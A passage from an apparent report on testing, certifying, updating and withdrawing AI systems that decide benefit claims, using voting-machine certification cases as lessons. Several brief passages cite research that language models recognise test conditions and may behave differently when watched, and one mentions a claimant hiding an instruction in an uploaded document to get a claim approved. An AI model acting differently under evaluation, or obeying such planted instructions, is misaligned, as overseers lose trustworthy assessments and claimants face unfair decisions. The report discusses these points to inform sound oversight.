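Invented claims work better for testing the ordinary programs around the model. If a program enters zero for missing wages, one claim with missing wages will reveal the error, just as one split ballot could have revealed the fault in Northampton. Invented claims are less useful for testing the model itself, because a tester can't be sure they resemble real claims in every way that affects the score.

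A tester can learn more from near misses than from a count of errors. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. It then used the highest probabilities to forecast harmful answers across up to a thousand times as many questions. The agency's tester could similarly look at valid claims that score just below 0.9. If many score 0.88, the model will probably refuse some valid claims in use, even if it refused none in the test. Such forecasts depend on the pattern continuing beyond the test data.

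The 95 per cent confidence applies only to claims that resemble the tested ones. No sample of past claims includes people affected by next year's change in the law, and a large employer's collapse could bring in thousands of claims unlike those in the sample.

Some AI models can also tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models transcripts of tests and of real conversations. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the best about 89 per cent. Newer models generally did better. The study did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models which say they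 are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

A simple model that turns facts about a claim into a score is unlikely to do this. The risk is greater if an agency uses a general-purpose language model to read documents and recommend decisions. Tests of such a model should use real case files in their usual format, not neat examples that look like exam questions.

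### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations and fewer mistakes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, left out characteristics such as gender and nationality, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

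The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then measured the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This share was almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. City staff then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and most of this difference disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

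Many agencies would have put the model into full use at this point, but Amsterdam first ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It also now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22 per cent more often than men. That November the city announced it was dropping the system, after spending an estimated €500,000 on it.

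The earlier test had missed these problems even though it used real applications. One likely reason the model flagged too many people is that more than half of the cases in its training data were marked as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city could have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. Nobody has found such a clear explanation for the reversed bias.

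Chance may explain part of it, since 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing groups. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men, a difference of 22 per cent. If the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in nine. The city could still reasonably stop, because it had to show that the model was fair and the pilot had not done so. The model had also failed to reduce investigations, which it was built to do.

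Testing worked in Amsterdam because the city compared the results with its aims and was willing to abandon the project. But some people, including the city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, thought the project should never have reached a pilot. The council argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The process was still unfair after the city dropped the model and went back to caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

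The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the city's earlier claims that the model treats groups more equally and assesses applications better than staff do. The pilot failed to confirm those claims.

### Pilots in stages

A pilot on real decisions tests the whole process under working conditions, including incomplete files, new kinds of cases and rushed staff. It also exposes people to a system that may be wrong, so an agency should begin with stages in which errors cannot harm anyone.

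Testing could start by running the model on last year's claims. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of OpenAI's chatbots. OpenAI took real conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. For types of bad behaviour whose frequency changed substantially after release, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The replayed conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. When asked, a model labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test runs as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations, and the rate for replayed conversations was much closer to that of real ones.

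Replay has limits too. One type of bad behaviour was 21 times as common as replay had predicted, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replayed ones.

Next, the agency could run the model on new claims without showing anyone the scores, while staff decide the claims as usual. This would show whether new claims differ from last year's, but not how staff behave once they can see a score, so the agency eventually needs to test the model in live use.

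That stage could cover 5 per cent of claims, chosen at random. With 4,000 valid claims a week, it would include 200 of them and reach 1,497 in under eight weeks. If the model wrongly refused 2 per cent of valid claims, about four people a week would be affected, compared with 80 if it handled every claim. Before any refusal took effect, the agency could require a redetermination, in which a qualified person decides the case again from the evidence without seeing the system's answer. The agency would also need to redetermine a sample of the claims the model passed to find out what it had missed.

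Random selection also allows a fair comparison with the existing process, because the claims that staff handle in the usual way serve as a comparison group. The agency will see staff errors, however, only if it also decides a sample of those claims a second time. In Amsterdam the model took over the first screening of all incoming applications, so the city could not compare the model's errors with those of caseworkers over the same period.

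Before each stage, the agency should write down what results would end the pilot, because a limit set in advance makes it easier to stop. Some of Amsterdam's team wanted to continue after the pilot, and its manager suggested another 12 months of testing and refinement. Further work might have fixed the model, but people who have spent years on a project can usually find a reason to try once more.

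## Updates, faults in use and the power to withdraw approval

Even a good pilot covers only the version the agency tried. Voting systems change after certification because manufacturers fix faults, parts go out of production and researchers discover new attacks. Every change creates a version that nobody has fully tested, so a certifier needs rules about which changes require new tests.

### How a certified system may change

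Under the EAC's manual, manufacturers normally have two routes for changing a certified system. A minor change must not alter how the system counts votes, harm its accuracy or security, or change its overall configuration, and a laboratory should be able to review it in less than about 100 hours. The laboratory endorses the change as minor or reclassifies it, and the EAC makes the final decision. Any larger change is a modification, which needs a test plan, new tests and a new certificate. A manufacturer that installs a change without approval can lose the certificate, and the EAC can bar it from submitting anything else until it corrects the problem.

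The minor route for software exists partly for security. The Election Assistance Commission's *NOC 19-01*, a 2019 notice, justifies it by how quickly cyber threats develop and the need to respond when states change their requirements.

If officials cannot use a system in a coming federal election without a change, and there is no time to test it fully, the manufacturer and the state's chief election official can ask for an emergency waiver up to five days before the election. The manufacturer must attest that the change works, and a laboratory does as much testing as it can. The remaining tests take place after the election, when a fault may already have affected the count.

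EAC staff can inspect machines in the field only with the permission of state or local officials. If they don't inspect a county's machines and the county never compares the machines' hashes with the approved ones, an unapproved version can go unnoticed for years.

### Uncertified software in California

In autumn 2003 California officials learned that Alameda County was using Diebold software that the state had not approved. Kevin Shelley, the secretary of state, ordered an audit of the 17 counties that used Diebold equipment, and the auditors found unapproved software in all of them. The software in 14 counties had at least passed federal laboratory testing, but the software in the other three, including Los Angeles, had not.

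The following March, more than a third of San Diego County's polling places opened late for the presidential primary. Diebold had supplied a new device for preparing voters' access cards shortly before the election. When the device's battery ran down, it started up in Windows instead of the voting program, and poll workers did not know what to do. Shelley's staff also concluded that Diebold had installed a new touchscreen, the AccuVote-TSx, in four counties before the model had finished testing or received federal approval. On 30 April 2004 Shelley banned that model and let other counties keep their touchscreens only under new security conditions. Diebold later paid $2.6 million to settle a lawsuit by the state and Alameda County.

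Voters had been using different software from what the state had approved. The approval process did not include inspecting the machines in the counties, so the state found the mismatch only when Shelley sent auditors. Nobody showed that the unapproved software had changed a result, and some of the newer versions may well have been better than the approved ones.

### A security update that waited

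Since 2020, nearly everyone who votes in person in Georgia has used a Dominion ballot-marking device. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist working for voters who were suing the state, found several ways to install software on the device that could change votes. The court received his report in July 2021, and in June 2022 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory listing nine weaknesses. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election.

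Dominion wrote a new version, which the EAC certified in March 2023. Georgia's officials decided not to install it until after the 2024 presidential election. Updating more than 30,000 devices at half an hour each would take them 15,000 hours. They also pointed to a study commissioned by Dominion, in which the research organisation MITRE judged the attacks impractical as long as officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. Critics replied that this control had already failed in Coffee County, where allies of Donald Trump copied the state's election software in January 2021.

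In October 2026 the lawyer Cleta Mitchell was still demanding that upgrades be installed for weaknesses identified more than five years earlier, repeating a call by Georgia's State Election Board, according to *Election deniers say an obscure rule on Wi-Fi routers* (Saksa, 2026). Many of the machines were therefore probably still running the old version.

Federal certification caused only part of this delay. The EAC approved the new version about nine months after CISA's advisory, and Georgia then waited much longer to install it. Faster reviews would have helped less than a plan for updating 30,000 machines between elections. But officials who postpone an update are not necessarily careless, because installing a new version just before an election risks trouble like San Diego's.

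### Williamson County

On 26 October 2021 Williamson County, Tennessee, held a local election with Dominion equipment. Ballot-marking devices printed a QR code on each ballot, and scanners in the polling places read the code. When the polls closed, some scanners printed results that showed fewer ballots than the counters on their screens. The numbers did not match in half the precincts, according to WPLN's *Williamson County’s new voting machines get first test*. Officials counted the paper ballots by hand to get the right result.

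Pro V&V's *Engineer Change Order (ECO) Analysis Form*, a laboratory's review of the eventual fix, explains the fault. When a scanner misread a QR code, it rejected the ballot, as it should. But the misreading could also switch on a marker in the scanner's memory marking the ballot as provisional, and the software did not switch it off before the next ballot. The scanner then treated every later ballot as provisional. It counted these ballots on its screen but left them off the printed results, which exclude provisional ballots. If the fault began after 200 ballots and voters then scanned 400 more, the printout would show 200 and the screen 600.

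The office software included the missing ballots when officials uploaded the results, so the uploaded totals were right. A county that looked only at uploads might never have noticed the fault, and one that relied on the printouts would have published wrong totals. Williamson's officials found the fault because they had two counts to compare.

After Tennessee had done its own investigation, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) opened a formal one on 11 January 2022 and sent staff to the state (EAC, 2022). On 14 February Dominion supplied information that let the EAC trace the fault to the scanner's source code, and four days later the EAC received a fix. Dominion warned its other customers on 25 February, four months after the election. The EAC also told Alaska and Iowa about the fault, which neither state had reported. Both had approved the same configuration, but only Alaska was using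 it.

The fix was one line of code that switched the marker off before each scan. Pro V&V compared the old and new source code and confirmed that only this line and the version number had changed. It then printed 200 ballots, five for each of 26 activation codes from the election and 70 for the code that had caused the most trouble, and scanned each ballot ten times. The scanners never misread a code in these 2,000 scans.

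The printed totals in these tests were correct, but the laboratory never saw the new line work, because it matters only after a misreading. The laboratory's confidence must have come from reading the code and from Dominion's own tests. Relying on these is reasonable for one line whose purpose is obvious, but it would not be for a change of a thousand lines. The fix also left the cause of the scanners' misreadings unexplained.

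Pro V&V classified the fix as a minor change, on the grounds that it did not modify the counting logic. That classification is debatable, since the line determines whether hundreds of ballots appear in the printed results. Full tests would have kept the known fault in use for longer, so the quick route was probably right in this case. But the length of a change is a poor guide to its risk. The manual's other criterion, whether the change could affect the system's performance, is better, although a laboratory can't always tell in advance whether it could.

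The repair did not restore the state's confidence. In March 2022 Tennessee's secretary of state recommended that the county use different machines. The county switched at its next election, despite having little time to train poll workers.

### Who reports a fault

A manufacturer must tell the EAC about a malfunction within 15 business days, unless an operator's mistake was the only cause. It also has five business days to report each new state or county that takes delivery of its system. Without the resulting list of users, nobody could have known to warn Alaska.

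State and local officials can report problems too. They must give their names and either have first-hand knowledge of the fault or be responsible for the equipment. The EAC passes a report to other places with similar systems only if others who were present confirm it and the state's chief election official verifies it. These conditions filter out rumours, which are common after elections. They also allow a state official who approved the machines, and may be embarrassed by their failure, to block a warning to other states.

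A benefits agency would need to accept fault reports from a wider range of people than the EAC does. Voting machine faults often show up as totals that don't match, but a wrongly refused claim looks like any other refusal to the staff who process it. Claimants, advice charities and appeal judges are more likely to notice that a model keeps refusing people with two employers, but none of them could file a report under the EAC's rules.

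### Withdrawing a certificate

The EAC can decertify a system if it does not meet the standard or has changed without approval, or if the manufacturer has broken the programme's rules in a way that puts the system in doubt. The procedure has several steps:

1. The programme's director makes an informal inquiry after receiving a report from a named source who has used, tested or observed the system.
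2. If the report seems accurate and serious, a more senior decision-maker authorises a formal investigation into specific, numbered allegations.
3. If the evidence supports an allegation, the EAC sends the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.
4. The manufacturer has ten business days to ask for a chance to repair the system. The EAC agrees if a repair is reasonably possible before the next federal election, and a laboratory tests the result.
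5. If the system still does not comply, the EAC withdraws the certificate. The manufacturer can appeal.

The system remains certified throughout the first four steps, and the EAC keeps its findings confidential until the investigation report is complete because, according to its manual, unproven claims could confuse voters. But a county could hold an election without knowing what the investigators had found, as counties did in 2006 with software that Ciber had tested.

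The Election Assistance Commission's *How Does a Voting System Get Certified by the EAC?* calls decertification the "ultimate sanction". The EAC removes the system from its list of certified systems, tells election officials and forbids the manufacturer to call it certified. The machines still work, but in the District of Columbia and the eleven states that require federal certification, officials may have no legal way to use them. Officials in other states may be able to keep using them.

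The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) seldom withdraws a certificate. In 2010 ES&S scanners froze during tests before an election in Cuyahoga County, Ohio. The EAC concluded in December 2011 that the scanners did not comply with the standard, and ES&S fixed the faults in a new version. A repair like this is usually better for counties than a ban. A county that lost its system in August would have to choose another, find the money, wait for delivery and train its poll workers by November. If a common system lost its certificate, hundreds of counties would have to do this at once. At the start of 2026 only two systems were certified to the current standard (Election Assistance Commission, 2026).

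Under its *NOC 26-01* (2026), the Election Assistance Commission takes a certified system off the active list once no jurisdiction uses it and the manufacturer has stopped supporting it.

Shelley in 2004 and Bowen in 2007 withdrew approvals but let California counties keep using much of the equipment under conditions. Both could be firm because the counties could fall back on paper ballots and scanners. If users have no fallback, a certifier can threaten to withdraw approval, but manufacturers will know that it probably won't.

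### Who controls the certifier

The EAC has four seats, and no more than two commissioners may belong to the same party. Most of its formal powers require three votes. It had fewer than three members from December 2010 to January 2015 and again from March 2018 to February 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). For the last three years of the first gap, it had no members. These gaps delayed new standards and the accreditation of laboratories. Commissioners adopted VVSG 1.1 within three months of regaining a quorum in 2015, so the document was probably ready before then.

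In March 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the EAC to amend the VVSG, partly to stop systems from encoding votes in barcodes or QR codes. It also required the EAC to recertify systems to the new standard within 180 days and rescind certificates based on earlier ones. There are good technical arguments against barcodes, which voters can't check, but the timetable was unrealistic. Hart's revision of an already certified system took almost eleven months from application to certificate. When Trump signed the order, no system had been certified to VVSG 2.0, so rescinding the older certificates would have left no certified systems.

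The Election Assistance Commission's technical committee discussed changes for a VVSG 2.1 that summer, according to *August 2025 EAC Monthly Updates and Events* (2025), but the commissioners did not rescind the certificates. They also declined to add the order's proof-of-citizenship requirement to the national voter registration form. A federal judge blocked that requirement, ruling that the Constitution gives authority over elections to Congress and the states.

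One Republican commissioner, Donald Palmer, left on 30 April 2026. On 9 July the White House dismissed the two Democrats, Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland, by email, and the remaining Republican, Christy McCormick, resigned.

The administration says the president heads the executive branch and may remove officials who "may not be totally aligned with the important task of securing America's elections". It relied on *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that the president could dismiss a Federal Trade Commission member without cause. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (2026) reports that the administration gave no more specific reason for these removals. The administration also presents its election policy as protection against fraud and foreign interference. In July the Department of Homeland Security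 warned about Chinese-made parts in widely used voting machines, according to Just the News' *Homeland Security warns of Chinese parts in election machines* (2026).

Senator Mark Warner said the removals raised concerns about political interference. Two other senior Democrats, Alex Padilla and Joe Morelle, called them part of a plan to politicise elections (Barrow, 2026, *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting*). Election specialists expected little immediate effect. Verified Voting (2026) pointed out that state and local officials run elections, with or without commissioners.

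### What staff can do without commissioners

The staff's authority comes from policies that earlier commissioners approved. In August the Election Assistance Commission (2026) published a list of what that authority covers. Staff may continue to test and certify systems under the existing manual, supervise laboratories and pay out grants. They may not adopt or change the VVSG, revise the manuals, accredit a new laboratory or revoke an existing accreditation. If a laboratory were as poor as Ciber, the EAC could not revoke its accreditation, although NIST could still suspend the accreditation that NIST itself grants, as it did with SysTest.

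The commissioners had prepared for this. On 29 April, the day before Palmer left, all four voted to give the executive director and general counsel new four-year terms and to update the succession plan, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Reappointment of Executive Director and General Counsel* (2026). Only a quorum can fill those two posts. Hovland told Stella that the commissioners had put procedures in place so that the agency could work without them. Staff certified the VotingWorks system that September.

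According to Just Security's *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*, staff can also decertify systems but cannot process a manufacturer's appeal. A manufacturer that lost its certificate would have to apply again or go to court. A certifier's emergency rules should cover appeals as well as approvals, because otherwise the certifier could still withdraw approval without the main check on that power.

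### Decertification by declaration

After the removals, some election officials and experts feared that the president would use the empty commission to withdraw certificates before the November election. Democracy Docket's *Federal voting commission says it can’t change rules after Trump sacked leadership* argues that staff would have to follow the manual's full procedure, and that manufacturers and states could sue if staff did not. *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration* (2026), which Hovland co-wrote for the Center for American Progress, makes a similar argument. Neither source is neutral, since a Democratic election lawyer founded Democracy Docket and Hovland had just lost his job.

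They are nonetheless right about the manual, whose grounds for decertification do not include a president's declaration. A warning about foreign parts could start an inquiry, but investigators would have to show that a particular system broke a particular rule. Litigation over the executive order was pending in September 2026.

By October, Mitchell and others were promoting a different route, in which the commerce secretary would use a rule on foreign technology to order software upgrades and hand counts. Saksa objects that the rule probably does not cover voting machines, that most machines are older than the rule, and that its procedures were too slow for the 2026 election. The Constitution would be another obstacle, because it gives power over elections to the states and Congress.

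The manual offers less protection in the long run because it is a policy that three commissioners can change. The president could nominate new commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation and the limit of two per party, and they could rewrite the grounds for decertification and the standard.

A federal certifier for AI would face the same pressure, perhaps more of it, because AI companies have much more money at stake than voting machine manufacturers. Since *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect such a body by limiting the president's power to dismiss its members. The Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a separate 5–4 decision, but it relied on the central bank's unusual structure. A law that sets out the grounds and procedure for withdrawing approval would be harder to change than a manual. State auditors are another possibility, since a president cannot dismiss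 them.

### Models that change without notice

Georgia needed thousands of hours of work to update its machines. A hosted AI model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can change it for every customer in an afternoon. That makes repairs much easier, but an agency using the model may not know it has changed.

Small changes to an AI system can affect how well it works. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The June version was not worse at everything, but an agency that had written and tested its instructions in March would have been using a different system by June under the same product name.

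The usual remedy is version pinning, in which the customer's software uses one dated version of a model and the developer promises not to alter it. An agency should insist on this in its contract. However, developers retire old models, sometimes at a few months' notice. Pinning also preserves the version's weaknesses. If someone discovers that a claimant can get a claim approved by hiding an instruction in an uploaded document, the agency will be in Georgia's position, with a tested version that has a known flaw and an untested version that may not have it.

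The agency also can't compute the hash of a file on somebody else's server. It can instead test the service every day with claims whose earlier answers it has kept. As with rare faults, about 300 randomly chosen claims will usually reveal a change that affects 1 per cent of answers. The agency should choose different claims each day, because repeating the same 300 would miss the same changes again. This works well for a model that always gives a claim the same score. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the agency would need to know how much their answers normally vary.

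### When a change needs a new assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. This definition is sensibly based on a change's effects rather than the amount of code changed. But a provider often has to test a new version to learn whether it affects compliance. For benefits systems, the provider makes this judgement itself, whereas a voting machine manufacturer needs a laboratory and the EAC to agree that a change is minor. If the provider declared only that the system's accuracy was "appropriate", almost no change will clearly breach that declaration.

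The Act also exempts changes that the provider specified in advance for a system that continues to learn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea further for medical devices. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, what results they must achieve, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan needs the usual review.

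This could suit the benefits agency. Its plan might allow the vendor to retrain the model every quarter on new cases, but not to add new kinds of personal data or move the thresholds. Each new version would have to meet the earlier limit of 12 wrongful refusals among 9,700 valid claims, with separate limits for small groups. If a version failed, the agency would keep the old one. A claim's correct answer does not depend on the model, so staff could decide a bank of claims once and reuse it. The agency would hide the bank from the vendor and could run each new version on it in a few hours. It would have to replace some of the claims regularly, and all those affected by a change in the law.

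If such a plan lets each version wrongly refuse up to 10 per cent more people than the previous one, the error rate could more than double after eight compliant updates, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.1. The plan should therefore set a fixed limit on the error rate itself. The vendor could also train many versions and submit them until one passes. A model right at the permitted error rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so if the results were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one of 14 such models passed. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require the vendor to report the failures.

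The FDA's method also depends on a competent body reviewing the plan before the first change. If the vendor writes the plan and the agency signs it without much thought, the plan only gives the vendor permission to change the model.

### Withdrawing an AI system

Governments can take AI systems out of use without a certification law. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An agency using one of those models to decide claims would have lost it for 19 days, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Agencies should plan for the sudden loss of a model even if their own certifier never withdraws approval.

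Benefits agencies have an advantage over election officials because they can usually turn a model off without stopping their work. With 4,000 valid claims a week, the claim-scoring model would automatically refuse about 90 claims. If a trained person can decide ten claims a day, two people could take over those refusals. But if the agency used a language model to read and decide every claim, it would need more than 80 people to replace the model.

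An agency that dismisses its experienced staff after buying a system gives up this advantage. Michigan's unemployment agency reportedly cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its workforce, around the time it introduced MiDAS. As a condition of approval, a certifier could require an agency to test its fallback, for instance by switching the model off for one week a year and having staff decide the claims. The test would also show whether the agency could cope if the certifier withdrew approval.

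## Records that let a result be checked without trusting the software

Certifiers use code review, testing and change control to judge whether software can be trusted. They can avoid part of that question if there is an independent record, meaning evidence, separate from the software, that people can use to work out the correct result again. The usual example is a hand-marked ballot.

### Software independence

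Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST proposed software independence in 2006, fifteen years before VVSG 2.0 made it a requirement. In a system with this property, a hidden software fault cannot change the outcome without leaving evidence that somebody could find. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests testing a design by imagining an attacker who can secretly replace any of its software. If the attacker could change the winner and leave no evidence, the design depends on its software. The test also covers ordinary mistakes that a laboratory missed. Rivest thinks it is effectively impossible to show that a complex program has no such mistakes, so the evidence has to come from outside the software.

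In the strong form of software independence, people can also recover the right outcome without a new election. In the weak form, they can detect a wrong outcome but not correct it. For example, a cryptographic proof like Swiss Post's might fail a check after the election and show that a server had replaced votes. If nobody could recover the original votes, the voters would have to vote again.

The result from a paperless voting machine can't be checked without trusting its software. The machine prints totals when the polls close, but they come from the same memory as the electronic result, so a recount only repeats what the software stored.

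Hand-marked ballots counted by a scanner pass the strong form of this test. The voter makes the record before any counting software is involved, and people can count the ballots themselves if they doubt the scanner. They can also usually agree on how to read a ballot. According to *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020), the state board in Minnesota's 2008 US Senate election could interpret all but about 1 in 10,000 of the 2.4 million votes.

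Ballot-marking devices are disputed because only the voter can tell whether the printout is right, although a hand count of the printouts can expose a faulty scanner. Rivest classifies these devices as software independent on the assumption that enough voters check their printouts and report errors. If too few did, he thought officials might have to educate voters.

Appel and Stark consider this too weak. A voter who finds a wrong name on the printout can get a fresh ballot but cannot prove that the device made the mistake, because nobody else saw what the voter chose. If a device alters 5 per cent of the votes in a contest and 7 per cent of the affected voters notice, about 1 voter in 285 will complain, and few officials would cancel an election over that. Appel and Stark want voting systems to meet two further conditions. A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes an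 outcome, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct, whatever the software did. In their view, hand-marked ballots meet both conditions if officials look after them properly, and ballot-marking devices meet neither.

Read literally, the original definition would also accept a system that raised an alarm after every election, since no error would then go undetected. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out this gap and calls for a limit on false alarms. It also distinguishes a verifiable system from a verified election. A county that keeps hand-marked ballots has a verifiable system, but it has not verified an election until someone checks those ballots.

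### 197 missing ballots in Humboldt County

After the November 2008 election, Humboldt County in northern California let volunteers run its paper ballots through an ordinary office scanner and publish the images, so that anyone could count them. The images included 197 ballots from a precinct in Eureka that were missing from the results the county had already declared official.

The county's office software came from Premier, formerly Diebold, and stored ballots in batches called decks. The North Coast Journal, a local newspaper, reported that the first batch, Deck Zero, could disappear during normal work without leaving a trace. The manufacturer already knew about the fault, but the secretary of state's office did not. California's 2007 review had missed it, perhaps because the reviewers had a newer version of the software. The California Secretary of State (2009) reported that two other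 counties used the same version as this county in that election and had no similar trouble. A clean result in one county was therefore poor evidence about another. State investigators also found that the software's log did not record the deletion of a deck.

Humboldt used the paper ballots to correct its results without holding a new election. The volunteers' scanner was not certified, and it did not need to be, because anyone who doubted an image could ask to compare it with the ballot.

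### Could audits replace certification?

Drawing on cases like this, Philip Stark, a Berkeley statistician, and David Wagner, who led California's source-code reviewers in 2007, argued in a 2012 article, also called "Evidence-Based Elections", that an election should find the winner and produce "convincing evidence that it found the real winners", or else report that it can't. The Election Academy, a University of Minnesota blog, quotes their formula from a draft: evidence = auditability + auditing.

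A voting system is auditable if it leaves a trustworthy audit trail. A compliance audit first checks that the trail is complete and intact enough to rely on. A risk-limiting audit then checks a random sample of ballots. If the reported winner is wrong, this audit has a known minimum chance of leading to a full hand count.

Stark and Wagner thought that officials who did both could safely use uncertified equipment. They argued that certification raises prices, keeps out new manufacturers and slows improvement, while an audit gives more direct evidence about the election in question. If counties had to audit every election instead of buying certified equipment, they would want the most accurate scanner available, because a more accurate first count means less counting by hand.

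This argument is persuasive about the accuracy of the count, but a certificate covers much more. Verified Voting's *The Role of Risk-Limiting Audits in Evidence-Based Elections* says such an audit checks only whether a full hand count of the paper would produce the same outcome. The audit would not reveal that a blind voter could not use the machine, or that voters went home because it kept breaking down, since neither problem leaves a ballot to count. Hart's 2007 system, whose logs let someone work out the order of the votes, could have passed every audit while exposing how people voted.

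The audit also needs a good record, so someone has to check that the equipment can produce one. Rivest notes that the paper must be legible and durable enough to use after the election. A laboratory can test for this, and can reject a device that can print on a ballot after the voter has looked at it. Jamroga and colleagues add that testing the code still helps elections run smoothly, although confidence in the outcome should not depend on it.

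A certifier could therefore put less effort into examining the counting software and more into accessibility, secrecy, reliability and the paper itself, provided that the audits actually take place. Rivest would prefer to prohibit systems without an independent record, but if a certifier accepted one, he would expect a formal proof that the software is correct and publication of its source code.

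### How many voters check the printout

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues measured how often voters notice a wrong printout. In 2019 they set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with real voting machines they had converted to print ballots. The 241 participants believed they were testing how easy the machines were to use. They voted in 13 contests from the city's previous election, and the machine changed one choice on every printout.

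Ninety-one participants received no special instructions. An observer saw 40 per cent of them look at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. The researchers tried several ways to improve this with the other participants:

| Help given to participants | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
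| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| Statement at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Question at the scanner about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

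The statement got nearly everyone to look, but most still missed the error. Participants did much better when they had a written list to compare with the printout and a poll worker asked whether they had reviewed it. That result comes from only 21 people, and most real voters do not bring a list. People may check more carefully in a real election, but Appel and Stark report that 47 per cent of voters observed in a 2018 Tennessee election did not inspect their printouts. The others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, with 18 contests on the ballot.

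To reverse a 1 per cent margin where each polling place has 1,000 voters, an attacker needs about five misprinted votes per polling place to go uncorrected. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that each polling place would receive about 20 complaints if voters corrected 80 per cent of the misprints, which might prompt an investigation, but only 1.25 if they corrected 20 per cent. At the 6.6 per cent measured when voters had no help, the same calculation gives about one complaint for every three polling places.

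The devices let people of all abilities vote in the same way and handle several languages easily, whereas people who mark ballots by hand sometimes make mistakes that invalidate a vote. Bernhard and colleagues still recommend hand-marked ballots as the safest choice until somebody shows that voters check printouts well enough in real elections.

### Georgia's three counts

Georgia counted its 2020 presidential votes by machine, then by hand in what officials called a risk-limiting audit, and then by machine again. Joe Biden led each time by about 12,000 votes out of five million. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican secretary of state, said the hand count proved that the machines had counted accurately and that "no votes were flipped".

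Stark (2024) argues in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* that there is no evidence that the election outcome Georgia reported was either wrong or right. Counting the printouts from the state's ballot-marking devices could not show whether the devices had printed what voters chose. The state also had no procedure for recording voters' complaints about wrong printouts, so nobody knows how many complaints there were.

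Stark also found that Fulton County, which includes Atlanta, had not kept track of its paper records. Its hand counters filled in 1,927 tally sheets, but 11 of them, with more than 3,900 votes, were never added to the audit's totals. In one precinct, the first count gave Donald Trump 193 election-day votes, the machine recount 162 and the hand count 243. During the machine recount, staff scanned the same 214 printouts twice within about five minutes. Stark could tell because the same votes appeared in the same order both times, including write-ins for Willie Nelson and Alexander Hamilton.

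Raffensperger attributed the differences between the first count and the hand count to human error, citing a study that found error rates of up to 2 per cent in hand counts. That rate cannot explain a difference of 50 votes in 193. The official audit report concluded that there was sufficient evidence that the state had reported the correct winner, and the director of VotingWorks, which supplied the audit software, agreed. The hand count also revealed some mistakes in the first count, including thousands of ballots that several counties had left out.

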